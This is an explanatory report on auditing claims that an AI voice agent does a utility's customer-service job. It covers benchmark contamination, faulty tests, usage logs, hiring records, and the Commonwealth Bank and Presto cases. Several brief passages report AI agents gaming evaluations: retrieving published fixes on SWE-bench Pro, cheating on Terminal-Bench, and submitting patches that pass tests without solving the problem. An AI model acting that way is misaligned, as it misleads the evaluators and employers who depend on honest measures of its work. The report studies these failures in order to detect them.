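The problems and their solutions are on the internet, so they end up in models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's ID. Having seen the problems in training raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, including one whose tests require a parameter that isn't in the description. The model's written reasoning mentions the parameter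 and the software version that introduced it.

Faulty tests lower scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. The most common fault was that tests required a detail the problem description did not specify, such as a function name, and therefore rejected working patches.

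The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems that OpenAI examined, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a flawless programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best model at the time scored 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark could measure little further progress.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Engineers counted 249 broken tasks out of 731, and a review that relied more on AI agents counted 200. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By the engineers' count, only 66 per cent of the tasks are sound, so a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least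 14 per cent of the benchmark. By the lower count, the minimum is 8 per cent. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, since the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the task description left out.

Agents can also find the answer during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports research at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro, the agent had retrieved the published fix rather than working it out. Its score fell sharply once Cursor closed off the project's history and restricted internet access. Looking things up can be part of the job, as when a representative finds the answer in the company's knowledge base. But a score that depends on finding published fixes will overstate how well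 the agent handles new faults, which have none.

The utility could test the agent on the same data used to build it, even without using a public benchmark. This would happen if the vendor built the agent on recorded calls and the test cases came from the same recordings. The auditor can avoid this by testing the agent on calls recorded after the vendor last changed the system.

### What a pass or a fail hides

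A score shows how often an agent succeeded, but not whether it reasoned correctly, found the answer online or failed because of a fault in the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should read the logs of test runs, which record every instruction, step and result. (These are different from usage logs, which come from real use.)

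Kirgis and colleagues' main example, τ-bench Airline, resembles the work of the utility's representatives. An agent handles an airline's customer service under a written policy. It talks to a customer played by a language model, searches a database and changes bookings. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the benchmark's 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, and used these to write instructions for two language models that read the logs. Then they checked each task by hand.

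Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The agents' average pass^5 (all five attempts right) was 20.8 per cent on all 50 tasks and 40.0 per cent on the 25 sound ones.

Those two figures imply that the agents scored almost nothing on the faulty tasks. An average of 20.8 per cent on 50 tasks equals 10.4 tasks, and 40.0 per cent on 25 equals 10, which leaves 0.4 of a task for the 25 faulty ones. This would happen if the faulty tasks were nearly impossible, but also if the researchers had dropped the hardest tasks, and they did start their search from tasks with low success rates. The manual check makes the second explanation less likely, as do another research team's earlier reports of many of the same faults. Still, Kirgis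 and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks instead of repairing them, so the 40.0 per cent may not hold for a corrected set of 50.

The same logs showed that pass^5 could also overstate how good an agent is. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps pressing for something that the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar. Both models are old, but a call centre could still have this problem today. Real callers may press for refunds much more often than the customers in a test, and an agent that gives in will then do worse at work than its score suggests.

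Some evaluators would reply that only outcomes matter, because a caller who gets the right refund does not care how the agent arrived at it. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a test exists to predict behaviour, and a success that came from a shortcut may disappear after a small change in the setting. This is persuasive for tests, but outcomes deserve more weight in the workplace, where the auditor can count wrong refunds directly. The other objection is that language models have to read most of the logs and also make mistakes. The proposed safeguard is to have people label a separate sample of logs, so that the evaluator knows the models' error rate.

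Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, began to require full logs for every successful run after its organisers discovered cases of cheating. An auditor can ask a vendor for the same logs, and should examine failed runs as well, because a faulty test case can cause a failure.

### Different tools, instructions and versions

Even a sound test with a careful judge measures a system in one setting, and weak tools in that setting make the score too low. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its version of SWE-bench Verified with better software, better test environments and higher limits on how much text a model could process. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the models' scores improved significantly. In the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures on some benchmarks. An agent could therefore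 do better than its published score at a company with good software, and worse at a utility whose billing system is slow and often unavailable.

Tests with complete instructions overstate how well an AI system will do at work where people leave things unsaid. Cognition cites a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that lists which features the agent can ignore, which version of a program its own must match and how much faster it must be. By contrast, FrontierCode's task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent has to learn the project's conventions from the code. Epoch AI noticed self-contained requests in tests of office work, and these inflate scores in the same way.

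Familiar test data also raises scores. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of simple fixes to a few well-known projects, so a model that scores well may not do as well on a company's private code. A voice agent tested on standard tariffs could struggle with an old contract that only 300 households still have.

An update can improve or worsen results, and a higher score doesn't guarantee that every kind of error has become rarer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of patches that passed the automatic tests rose a lot, but METR's maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. A utility that tracked only the pass rate would have seen the improvement and missed the increase in faulty patches that passed.

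### Estimating the gap

The causes push in different directions, and each one calls for a different check:

| Difference between test and work | Effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks replace acceptance by users | usually too high | users review cases that passed |
| The system has seen the cases or can look up the answers | too high | use cases newer than the system |
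| Tests demand details that nobody asked for | too low | experts review cases that failed |
| The test's tools are worse than the employer's | too low | repeat the test with the employer's tools |
| Instructions are clearer, or data cleaner, than at work | too high | use real requests, unedited |
| The vendor has updated the system | either | repeat the test after each update |

Two errors in a test score can cancel, so the score may be about right by accident. There is also no standard amount to subtract from a score to predict results at work. METR's 24-point gap comes from five models and three software projects, and there is no reason to expect the same gap in a call centre.

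An auditor can, however, measure the part of the gap that comes from grading. Suppose the utility's agent passes 90 per cent of its automatic test cases. Experienced representatives then review a random sample of passed and failed cases without seeing the grades. They reject 10 per cent of the passed cases and accept 30 per cent of the failed ones. The share of acceptable work is

(0.90 × 0.90) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.84.

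The agent's real result on the test is therefore about 84 per cent, not 90. The representatives should also review, in the same way, some calls handled by colleagues, because they may reject a few of those too, as the maintainers did with a third of the human patches. This correction does not address stale cases, tidy instructions or missing tools. The auditor can remove those problems only by changing the test or looking at the agent's work with real callers.

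## What usage logs and company records show

Premise 5 is that people use the system for the job's work. An agent can handle real callers well and still do little of the job if the employer sends it few calls or callers refuse to talk to it. Much of the evidence is in vendors' usage logs, which record what people asked an AI system to do and what it did. The rest is in employers' rosters, case files, complaints and other records they would keep even without AI.

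### How the Anthropic Economic Index measures conversations

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) is the January 2026 edition of Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its Claude models. It analyses a random sample of one million conversations from Claude's chat service and one million records from the company's application programming interface (API), which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The data come from one week of November 2025.

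Claude itself sorted this material, which protects users' privacy because nobody has to read their conversations. The researchers put a fixed set of questions to Claude about each conversation and used its answers as data. Claude matched each conversation to a task in O*NET and also judged:

- complexity, including how long the task would take a person without AI and how long it took with AI
- skill, such as the years of schooling someone would need to understand the request
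- purpose, which could be work, coursework or personal
- autonomy, meaning how much of the decision-making the user left to Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme)
- success, meaning whether Claude completed the task

The index also records how people work with Claude. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. A directive conversation can still score low on autonomy. For example, a request to translate a paragraph into French leaves Claude few decisions. An auditor needs both measures, because a voice agent might work without interruption but follow a script for every decision.

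The January figures for chat and for API traffic, which is mostly automated, differ a lot:

| | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 46% | 74% |
| Directive | 32% | 64% |
| Successful, in Claude's judgement | 67% | 49% |
| Estimated time for a person without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time for a person with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

Autonomy averaged 3.4 in chat and was lower in API traffic. Businesses hand over tasks more completely than chat users do, but those tasks are shorter and involve fewer decisions.

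Appel and colleagues suggest that chat succeeds more often than API use because users can clarify and correct as they go. The difference may also be partly due to how success was judged. API requests can't be linked to earlier ones, so Claude judged a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, which could make a successful task look unfinished.

The researchers checked Claude's ratings against a person's on a small set of chats that the company had permission to read because users had sent feedback on them. For API traffic they used internal and synthetic data. They dropped questions that Claude answered badly, and they kept a simple question about success because Claude's answers to it matched human ratings better than its answers to a detailed one. They claim only "directional accuracy". The ratings are reasonable evidence that Claude succeeds more often at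 personal chores (78 per cent) than at software development (61 per cent), but they are weak evidence for the exact figures.

### From conversations to jobs

In 49 per cent of occupations, Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks by January 2026. A vendor could easily misuse this figure, because it combines the activity of all users across several reports. If ten call centres each used Claude for a different one of a representative's ten tasks, the combined data would show 100 per cent coverage of the job, although no call centre had used Claude for more than one task.

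The March edition has the figures closest to the utility's case. Anthropic (2026) notes that automated customer service, such as help with payments and bills, is common in API traffic, so customer service representatives rank high on "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that Claude already does in the logs. Other businesses evidently use AI for similar work, which is a good reason to take the utility's claim seriously, but this is not evidence of how much of the work at this utility the voice agent does.

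The index labels tasks rather than the people who do them, so some of a customer service representative's work can be counted under another occupation. For example, tasks labelled as management rose from 3 to 5 per cent of chat between November and February, partly because people used Claude to answer customers' questions. What counts as one task can also change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many small API requests, and the index labels each one as a separate task. If a vendor's count of "tasks completed" doubles, an auditor should ask whether the agent did twice the work or started splitting it into smaller tasks.

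Anthropic's summary of the January report also gives a stricter measure, "effective AI coverage", which weights tasks by the time they take and by Claude's success rate. This changes the estimates for some occupations substantially. By this measure, data entry keyers and radiologists are more affected than a simple count of tasks implies, and teachers and software developers are less affected. An auditor would use a similar formula for coverage, but the inputs here are weaker, because a chat that matches one of a radiologist's tasks does not show that any hospital has handed that task over to AI.

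The choice of product also affects how much people delegate. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found that autonomy was 0.37 points higher on average in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated the same kinds of task more fully in Claude Code, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks. Writing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Among conversations on Anthropic's Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. Logs from a vendor's chat product are therefore a poor guide to how much help people give its voice agent, even if both run on the same model.

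### What users think AI can do

Logs don't show what users think of the tool, so Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 and linked the answers to usage. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own, choosing one of five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all".

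People who handed over whole tasks more often gave higher estimates. They may have learned from experience what AI can do, or they may have delegated more because they already believed in it, and the survey can't separate the two. Estimates also fell with work experience, and people with at least 15 years gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. Anthropic thinks experienced workers have knowledge that is hard for AI to copy. Their comments about judgement and context support this, though first-year staff may also have easier tasks.

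The estimates were higher than observed exposure in most occupations. Anthropic's explanation is that nobody does every task in an occupation, and that the survey reached people who use AI more than most. Both reasons are plausible, as is the simpler one that people overestimate. Professionals in CoworkerBench, the simulated working day, misjudged even their own results by a wide margin.

Respondents also differed from a call centre's staff. About 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, against 4 per cent of US employees, and only 12 per cent were women. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions, so managers mostly use Claude for other tasks. If the utility's supervisors log many sessions with an AI tool, that alone isn't evidence that the tool supervises anyone.

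### An index that outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's analysis, because the conversations are private. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) therefore built a similar index from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people who received free access to it. After they removed duplicates and non-English text, about 1.67 million conversations remained. A language model classified 47 per cent of them as relevant to work.

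The model wrote a one-line summary of each work-related conversation. A second model found the three O*NET tasks closest in meaning, and a third removed any task whose core activity did not match. About 15 per cent of the conversations were left with no task.

The results agree with Anthropic's on the broad pattern, with heavy use in computing, finance and the arts and little in law, but differ on how deeply AI has entered occupations. Somerstep and colleagues found that people used AI for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4 per cent of occupations, against about 4 per cent in an earlier Anthropic study. Neither figure is clearly right, because Somerstep and colleagues had older and fewer data and had to lower the number of conversations needed for a task to count. But a tenfold gap is a good reason not to rely on one vendor's estimate. Matching conversations to tasks can also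 produce misleading results. Their index shows heavy use in protective services, which includes police and guards, because O*NET lists translation among that field's tasks.

Usage data does not show whether an agent can do the tasks, so Somerstep and colleagues also tested this. They generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios from O*NET tasks in nine occupations that appear often in the index. Each scenario had an answer key listing the software tools the agent should call and the details it should enter. Their agent, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5, made about 60 per cent of the required calls correctly. It did better on the overall sequence of steps, averaging 4.08 out of 5. An agent at the utility with similar results might open the right account and choose the right form but enter the wrong meter reading.

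In a second version, the scenarios left out some information and a simulated user helped the agent. This help improved the overall workflow but made the agent's tool calls less accurate and its statements less faithful to what the tools had returned. A person's involvement may therefore not be a reliable safeguard, since someone steering the conversation may not notice the details.

The researchers conclude that agents can do more than people use them for. This is probably true, but the conversations they studied were with ChatGPT models from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini, while the agent they tested ran on a newer model. Kimi also wrote the scenarios and simulated both the tools and the user, and a language model judged the results. The utility could make a proper comparison by testing the same version of its agent on new examples of the kinds of call that its logs show the agent handling.

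### Passing every test and losing the users

Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, points out that an agent can pass every benchmark and still lose its intended users. Benchmarks cannot detect this loss, and monitoring software shows only that usage is falling, not why. The agent may perform poorly, it may perform well but be badly connected to the rest of the work, or managers may never have changed the procedures that staff have to follow.

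The usual measures of adoption require little use. Microsoft's dashboard for its Copilot assistant counts someone as an active user after one deliberate action in 28 days. Young cites data from ActivTrak, a company that monitors office work, showing that 57 per cent of AI users spent less than 1 per cent of their working hours in AI tools. In another ActivTrak analysis, of more than 120,000 workers, 82 per cent of AI users kept using the tools from one quarter to the next, but only about 2 per cent made AI a consistent part of their work. Almost all these companies have adopted AI by an active-user count, but the 2 per cent is much closer to the relevant figure for a claim that AI does a job.

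Young proposes sorting groups of staff into five stages, from noticing a tool to having it embedded in their work, with a threshold for each stage calculated from the logs. The method measures only teams, to avoid surveillance of individuals. So far Young has tried it only on synthetic populations, where it distinguished a healthy group from groups with five kinds of failure he had built in. He says nobody has checked the thresholds against real outcomes, so an auditor can use the method's questions without adopting its thresholds.

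An auditor has to measure adoption of a voice agent differently, because callers don't choose it. The utility decides which calls go to the agent, so a high call volume reflects only that decision. Callers can still reject the agent by asking for a person, hanging up, or writing a letter instead. An auditor should count these responses and compare the number of abandoned calls before and after the agent was introduced.

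### What the logs miss

A tool's usage log doesn't record work that people do outside the tool. Suppose an agent handles 7,000 of the 12,000 contacts that a utility's household team deals with each week, or 58 per cent. If the other 5,000 are disputes, letters and arrears that each take three times as long, the agent does only 32 per cent of the work by time. The vendor's log covers the 7,000 contacts, but only the employer can supply data on the other 5,000.

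Logs also don't record what happens to the output. Claude estimated that the average chat task took a person 15 minutes with its help, but the transcript ends before the user checks the answer, rewrites it or throws it away.

Usage logs leave out the tasks people don't give to an AI system and the people who don't use it. In the January data, Claude succeeded on half of the API tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours and half of the chat tasks that would take about 19 hours. In METR's tests, the same model succeeded half the time on tasks of about two hours. Anthropic attributes the difference to chat users breaking long tasks into steps and correcting Claude along the way, and to people bringing tasks they expect to work. If the utility's staff choose which cases to pass to the agent, its success rate will cover only the cases they trusted it with.

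Success rates in usage logs also depend on which users stay. In the March report, people who had joined at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, and still four points more likely after controlling for task, model and country. They may have learned to use Claude better, but the gap could also arise because people who joined just as early and gave up are no longer in the data, as Anthropic acknowledges.

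A customer may not discover a wrong credit until the next bill arrives, so any rating taken at the end of the call will miss the error. Suppose the agent closes 1,000 billing calls and 150 of those customers call back about the same bill, compared with 100 per 1,000 for the representatives the year before. The gap is five percentage points, and the utility's testable claim allowed two. To find these errors, the auditor has to follow each account past at least one more billing date.

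In the Economic Index, Claude grades whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Allowing for failures lowered the estimate to 1.2 points with chat data and 1.0 with API data. These lower figures are still too high if Claude overrates its success, and could be too low if it grades fragments of API sessions too harshly. In an audit, people should grade a random sample of the agent's calls, using the customer's account as well as the transcript.

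Anthropic sells the system it measures, and it chose the questions. But it publishes the data and the wording of its prompts, and it reports unfavourable figures, such as the 49 per cent. An employer that has already paid for a system or announced savings also has an interest in a good result. The auditor should therefore draw the sample directly from the full log, because a vendor that selects the calls can leave out the worst ones without changing any transcript.

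### Employer records that fill the gaps

Most employers already have the records that an auditor needs. The difficulty is that each of them can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI:

| Record | What it adds to the logs | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Case histories | whether the bill was right in the end, and who corrected it | staff may fix the agent's mistakes without noting them |
| Repeat contacts | problems that the agent closed but did not solve | customers also ring about something new, or give up |
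| Overtime and rosters | work that the agent left to people | storms and sick leave also raise overtime |
| Complaints | harm that customers noticed | many dissatisfied customers never complain |
| Abandoned calls | callers who rejected the agent | long queues also make people hang up |

An auditor can reduce these problems by comparing the same months in different years and checking whether several records change together. If repeat calls, overtime and complaints all rise in the month after the agent starts, and there was no storm, the agent is the most likely cause. If the log shows success for that month, the log is probably wrong.

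### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The bank reportedly put the fall at 2,000 calls a week. Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union said the bank would not be open about call volumes, and took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

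The bank reversed the cuts in August, while the case was still under way, and promised the 45 staff an apology. Those who still wanted to leave could take a payment. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would last several months.

The union was a party to the dispute, so its account is not neutral. But the bank's reversal and reported admission support the main point, that the people in those jobs still had work to do.

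The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts from the start. Spread over 45 people, that is 44 calls each, or about nine per working day. Assuming ten minutes per call, the bot saved about 333 hours a week, the work of roughly nine full-time people. The bank may have counted other savings, or it may have been cutting jobs based on a forecast that the bot would take more calls later.

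Both sides could also have been right about the calls. As an invented example, if staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week, demand rose to 54,000, and the bot took 2,000, staff would now answer 52,000. That is 2,000 fewer than without the bot, but 2,000 more than before. An employer that wants to cut jobs needs to know the change from before, although a vendor that wants to sell a bot will quote the reduction compared with having no bot.

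Weekly counts of calls received, finished by the bot, passed on and abandoned would have shown whether the bot had taken over the work of 45 people. The union did not have these figures, but overtime and team leaders answering phones were good substitutes, since neither depends on the bot's log. Even heavy use of the bot did not prove that it had taken over this work, though the case does not show that the bot was bad at answering calls.

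### Why headcount moves without AI, and AI without headcount

The number of people an employer needs depends on three things:

people needed = cases × human hours per case ÷ hours that each person works

An AI system that does part of the job reduces the human hours per case, but the number of cases can change at the same time. Suppose the utility has 200 representatives, its agent cuts the human hours per case by 20 per cent, and calls rise by 25 per cent. The utility still needs 200 people (1.25 × 0.80 = 1), so the agent's effect doesn't appear in its payroll. In a mild winter with 20 per cent fewer calls, it would need only 160 people even if the agent did nothing.

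An employer's stated reason for a job cut does little to show whether AI now does the work. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) mentions an analysis that gave AI as a reason for every one of nearly 4,500 job cuts in Australian technology in early 2026. Because AI was given as a reason for all of them, an auditor can't use it to identify the jobs that AI now does.

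How much rehiring shows depends on the details, though it might seem to be better evidence because it suggests that the employer tried AI and found that it could not do the job. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that Ford admitted in June 2026 that its automated quality systems had not matched the claims made for them. Over three years, Ford had "hired, promoted or brought back" about 350 veteran engineers to look for likely failures before a part reached the factory. A vice president, Charles Poon, said the company had wrongly thought that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would be enough.

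The article's details do not fully support its title, which suggests that Ford replaced these engineers with software and then rehired them. The 350 include engineers Ford promoted, who had never left, and new hires, who had never worked there. Many others were former employees, but the article does not give their number or their reasons for leaving, and some may have retired. Ford's statements are fair evidence that its software missed faults that experienced people could find, but not that AI had ever taken over 350 jobs. To find out how many it had taken over, an auditor would need the date of each departure and the reason for it.

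SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes a survey that the talent-assessment company SHL published on 29 October. SHL surveyed 2,036 employed adults, about half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Of the US respondents, 19.1 per cent said that an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return.

Press coverage interprets the figure in two ways. SmarterArticles presents it as a share of all the Americans surveyed, while the headline of a *Fortune* article by Joshua Hong (2026), *‘AI rebounding’*, presents it as a share of the workers AI had replaced. The first reading would mean that about 30 million of the roughly 160 million Americans in work had lost a job to AI and been invited back, which is hard to believe. The second would mean that employers asked back one in five of the workers AI had replaced.

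The survey included only people who had a job when they answered, so it left out people AI had replaced who were still looking for work. It also relied on workers knowing why their jobs were cut. It is decent evidence that some employers cut jobs too early, but it can't be used to estimate how many did.

Information Age also reports a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, which has a clearer starting group. Among hiring managers in the United States and Canada who had cut a role mainly because of AI, just under one in three later hired for the same or a similar one. The most common reasons were that AI needed more oversight and quality control than they had expected, and that they still needed people with relationship skills and knowledge of the company. Robert Half makes money from hiring, so it has an interest in this finding. The survey may also count a manager who cut 20 roles and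 refilled one the same as a manager who refilled all 20. The fact that the other managers did not rehire doesn't show that AI did the job, because the remaining staff may have absorbed the work.

### Jobs that employers never advertise

AI can also take over work without anyone losing a job. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

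One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent. An auditor who looked only at dismissals would see no effect, although the agent may be doing most of the new reviewing work. But a hiring plan is a forecast, and nobody can observe how many reviewers the company would have hired without the agent. A company that had planned to hire too many people could wrongly credit AI with the savings.

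The interviews are better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) draws on 66 interviews, with companies chosen for variety, not to represent the economy. All the companies were Anthropic's customers, so those that tried Claude and dropped it would be missing. A person who championed the purchase may also describe its effects generously. Anthropic benefits if people believe that its product does a lot of work and that few people lose their jobs to it.

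The same caution applies to Anthropic's account of its own workforce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior posts fell as a share of technical hiring while AI agents' working hours grew rapidly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises coverage in the *Guardian*, reports that the junior share has fallen from nearly 30 per cent to 9 per cent since March 2025. It adds that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report because Anthropic was expecting to list on the stock market. The junior share would also fall if Anthropic hired as many juniors as before but many more senior engineers.

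For the utility, the auditor should ask for the hiring plan from before it bought the agent, the call volumes that plan assumed, and the actual volumes that followed. Human hours per completed case, before and after, are a fairer comparison than headcount because they adjust for changes in call volume caused by growth or mild winters. The hours must include contractors, who appear in supplier invoices rather than on the payroll. Faisal reports that in Anthropic's interviews, contractors, especially offshore ones, were the first affected by reductions. A fall in those invoices may mean the agent has taken over work, while a rise may mean people elsewhere are doing it.

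## People behind the system

Investors in Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant-technology company, could not see how much work its contractors abroad were doing, because the percentage they saw counted only some of the people who worked on each order. Premise 6, that no hidden people do the job's work, concerns situations like this. To check it, an auditor has to find everyone who works on a case and add up their time.

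### Who took the orders at Presto

Presto Voice was a system for taking spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto told investors that "automated order completion" rates were 95 to 99 per cent at its largest customer's restaurants, and in January 2023 it claimed "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent. It also wrote in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking.

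Both rates counted only the restaurants' own staff. In the original version of Presto's own technology, which it deployed from September 2022, every order went through a person elsewhere:

1. Software turned the customer's speech into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of a worker at another site, often in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order into the ordering system.
4. Software read a confirmation back to the customer.

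This version could not process an order without the worker, so its intervention rate was 100 per cent. In June 2023 Presto began to pilot a version that could complete some orders alone, but workers entered about 70 per cent of orders. Even the narrow rate was lower than investors had heard. In December 2023 Presto said it averaged 85 per cent for restaurants using its own technology, and only some of them reached 95 per cent.

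The hidden workers also affected claims about accuracy. In January 2022 one executive told another that accuracy was not a major concern with humans involved and could reach 95 per cent or more. A test of finished orders would therefore have measured the workers' accuracy along with the software's. A year later another executive objected that Presto was quoting 95 per cent to investors while the AI was doing "NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration because the software handled the speech, but workers did the central task of entering the right items.

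Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The main facts are still secure, because Presto disclosed the 70 and 100 per cent figures in its own filings after it learned of the investigation. Less is known about its largest customer, whose restaurants used another supplier's technology. Presto took the 95 to 99 per cent figure from that supplier without verifying it, and the SEC found that Presto did not know in detail how much human work was behind it.

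The rate that Presto reported shows how often a restaurant's staff have to leave other work to take an order, which an owner might reasonably want to know, but it does not show whether software takes the orders. Overtime revealed the remaining work at Commonwealth Bank, whereas a restaurant's roster does not list a contractor's employees. An auditor needs the vendor's invoices and staffing contracts, and a list of the user accounts that entered or changed each order. The auditor could also place test orders with the remote workers disconnected, a test that Presto's original version would have failed on every order.

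### Intervention, containment and resolution

The terms Presto used blurred the difference between sparing one group of staff the work and doing it without people. Claims about voice agents can similarly confuse the intervention rate with the containment rate, which is the share of contacts that end without a transfer to a person, or the resolution rate, which is the share of contacts that solve the customer's problem.

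Suppose the utility's agent takes 10,000 household contacts in a month. It closes 8,500 and passes 1,500 to representatives. A check finds that 15 per cent of the closed contacts were unresolved, and those 1,275 customers get in touch again and reach a representative. The agent has therefore solved 7,225 problems, and people have stepped in on 2,775. The utility also receives 2,500 letters and other contacts that go straight to staff. Each rate now depends on which contacts go into the denominator:

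| | Contacts the agent closed (8,500) | Contacts the agent took (10,000) | All contacts (12,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 100% | 85% | 68% |
| Resolution | 85% | 72% | 58% |
| Intervention | 15% | 28% | 42% |

The figure of 85 per cent appears twice, with different meanings. If a vendor quoted it as containment, a buyer could easily mistake it for resolution, but only 72 per cent of the customers who reached the agent had their problem solved. The intervention rate of 28 per cent is far above the 5 per cent that the utility's testable claim allowed. The right column is the relevant one for a claim about the whole job function, because representatives used to answer the letters too.

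Containment can rise because an agent fails. If a customer calls three times about the same wrong bill and the agent closes each call, the log counts three contained calls while the bill is still wrong. Callers who hang up in frustration may also count as contained. An auditor can avoid both errors by counting problems instead of calls and following each problem until it is settled or the customer gives up.

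Counting steps instead of whole cases also makes a system look more independent. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, studied records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company, from the order to the payment of the invoice. They used the records to estimate which steps an agent could take alone. Their rule sends a step to a person in any of these situations:

- The records contain fewer than 50 examples of the situation.
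- The sums involved are large.
- Past practice gives little guide to what should happen next.

The study measured how unclear the next step was by its entropy, which is 0 bits if the same step always follows and 2 bits if four steps are equally likely. With an entropy limit of 2 bits, 72.2 per cent of steps could run without a person, but only 49.6 per cent of purchases could do so from start to finish. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3 and 7.1 per cent. The share of purchases is much lower because most pass through a few common steps, such as recording an invoice, and one referral brings a person into the case.

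A case completed without referral to a person may also be wrong. Pal and Bhattacharya simulated an agent that learned from the earlier 80 per cent of purchases. For the later purchases, it always chose the step that had most often come next in the earlier ones. With the 2-bit limit, 42.3 per cent of the later purchases needed no referral, but only 16.1 per cent also matched what had happened at every step. A mismatch is not always a mistake, since two actions may both be acceptable. The simulated agent was also very simple, so 16.1 per cent is a poor forecast for a modern one. But a vendor with the same results could report 72 per cent autonomy by counting steps, 42 per cent by counting cases without referral, or 16 per cent by counting only those that also had no mismatch.

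### Adding up the human time

Rates give a ten-second correction the same weight as a half-hour dispute, so they cannot show how much work is left for people. For that an auditor needs minutes:

human time = (escalated cases × minutes each) + (returning cases × minutes each) + (closed cases × monitoring minutes each)

Before the utility deployed the agent, representatives spent 8 minutes on each of its 10,000 contacts. The extra 2,500 contacts are left out here because staff handle them as before.

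| Work | Contacts | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** all contacts | 10,000 | 8 | 80,000 |
| **After:** escalated contacts | 1,500 | 12 | 18,000 |
| **After:** unresolved contacts that return | 1,275 | 14 | 17,850 |
| **After:** monitoring of closed contacts | 8,500 | 0.5 | 4,250 |
| **After:** total | | | 40,100 |

Human time falls by 39,900 minutes, or 50 per cent, although the agent closes 85 per cent of contacts. Escalated contacts take longer than the old average because they are harder and because the representative has to find out what the agent has already said. This reduces the saving from 85 to 77.5 per cent. Returning customers reduce it to 55 per cent, since a representative must also undo whatever the agent got wrong, and monitoring reduces it to 50 per cent.

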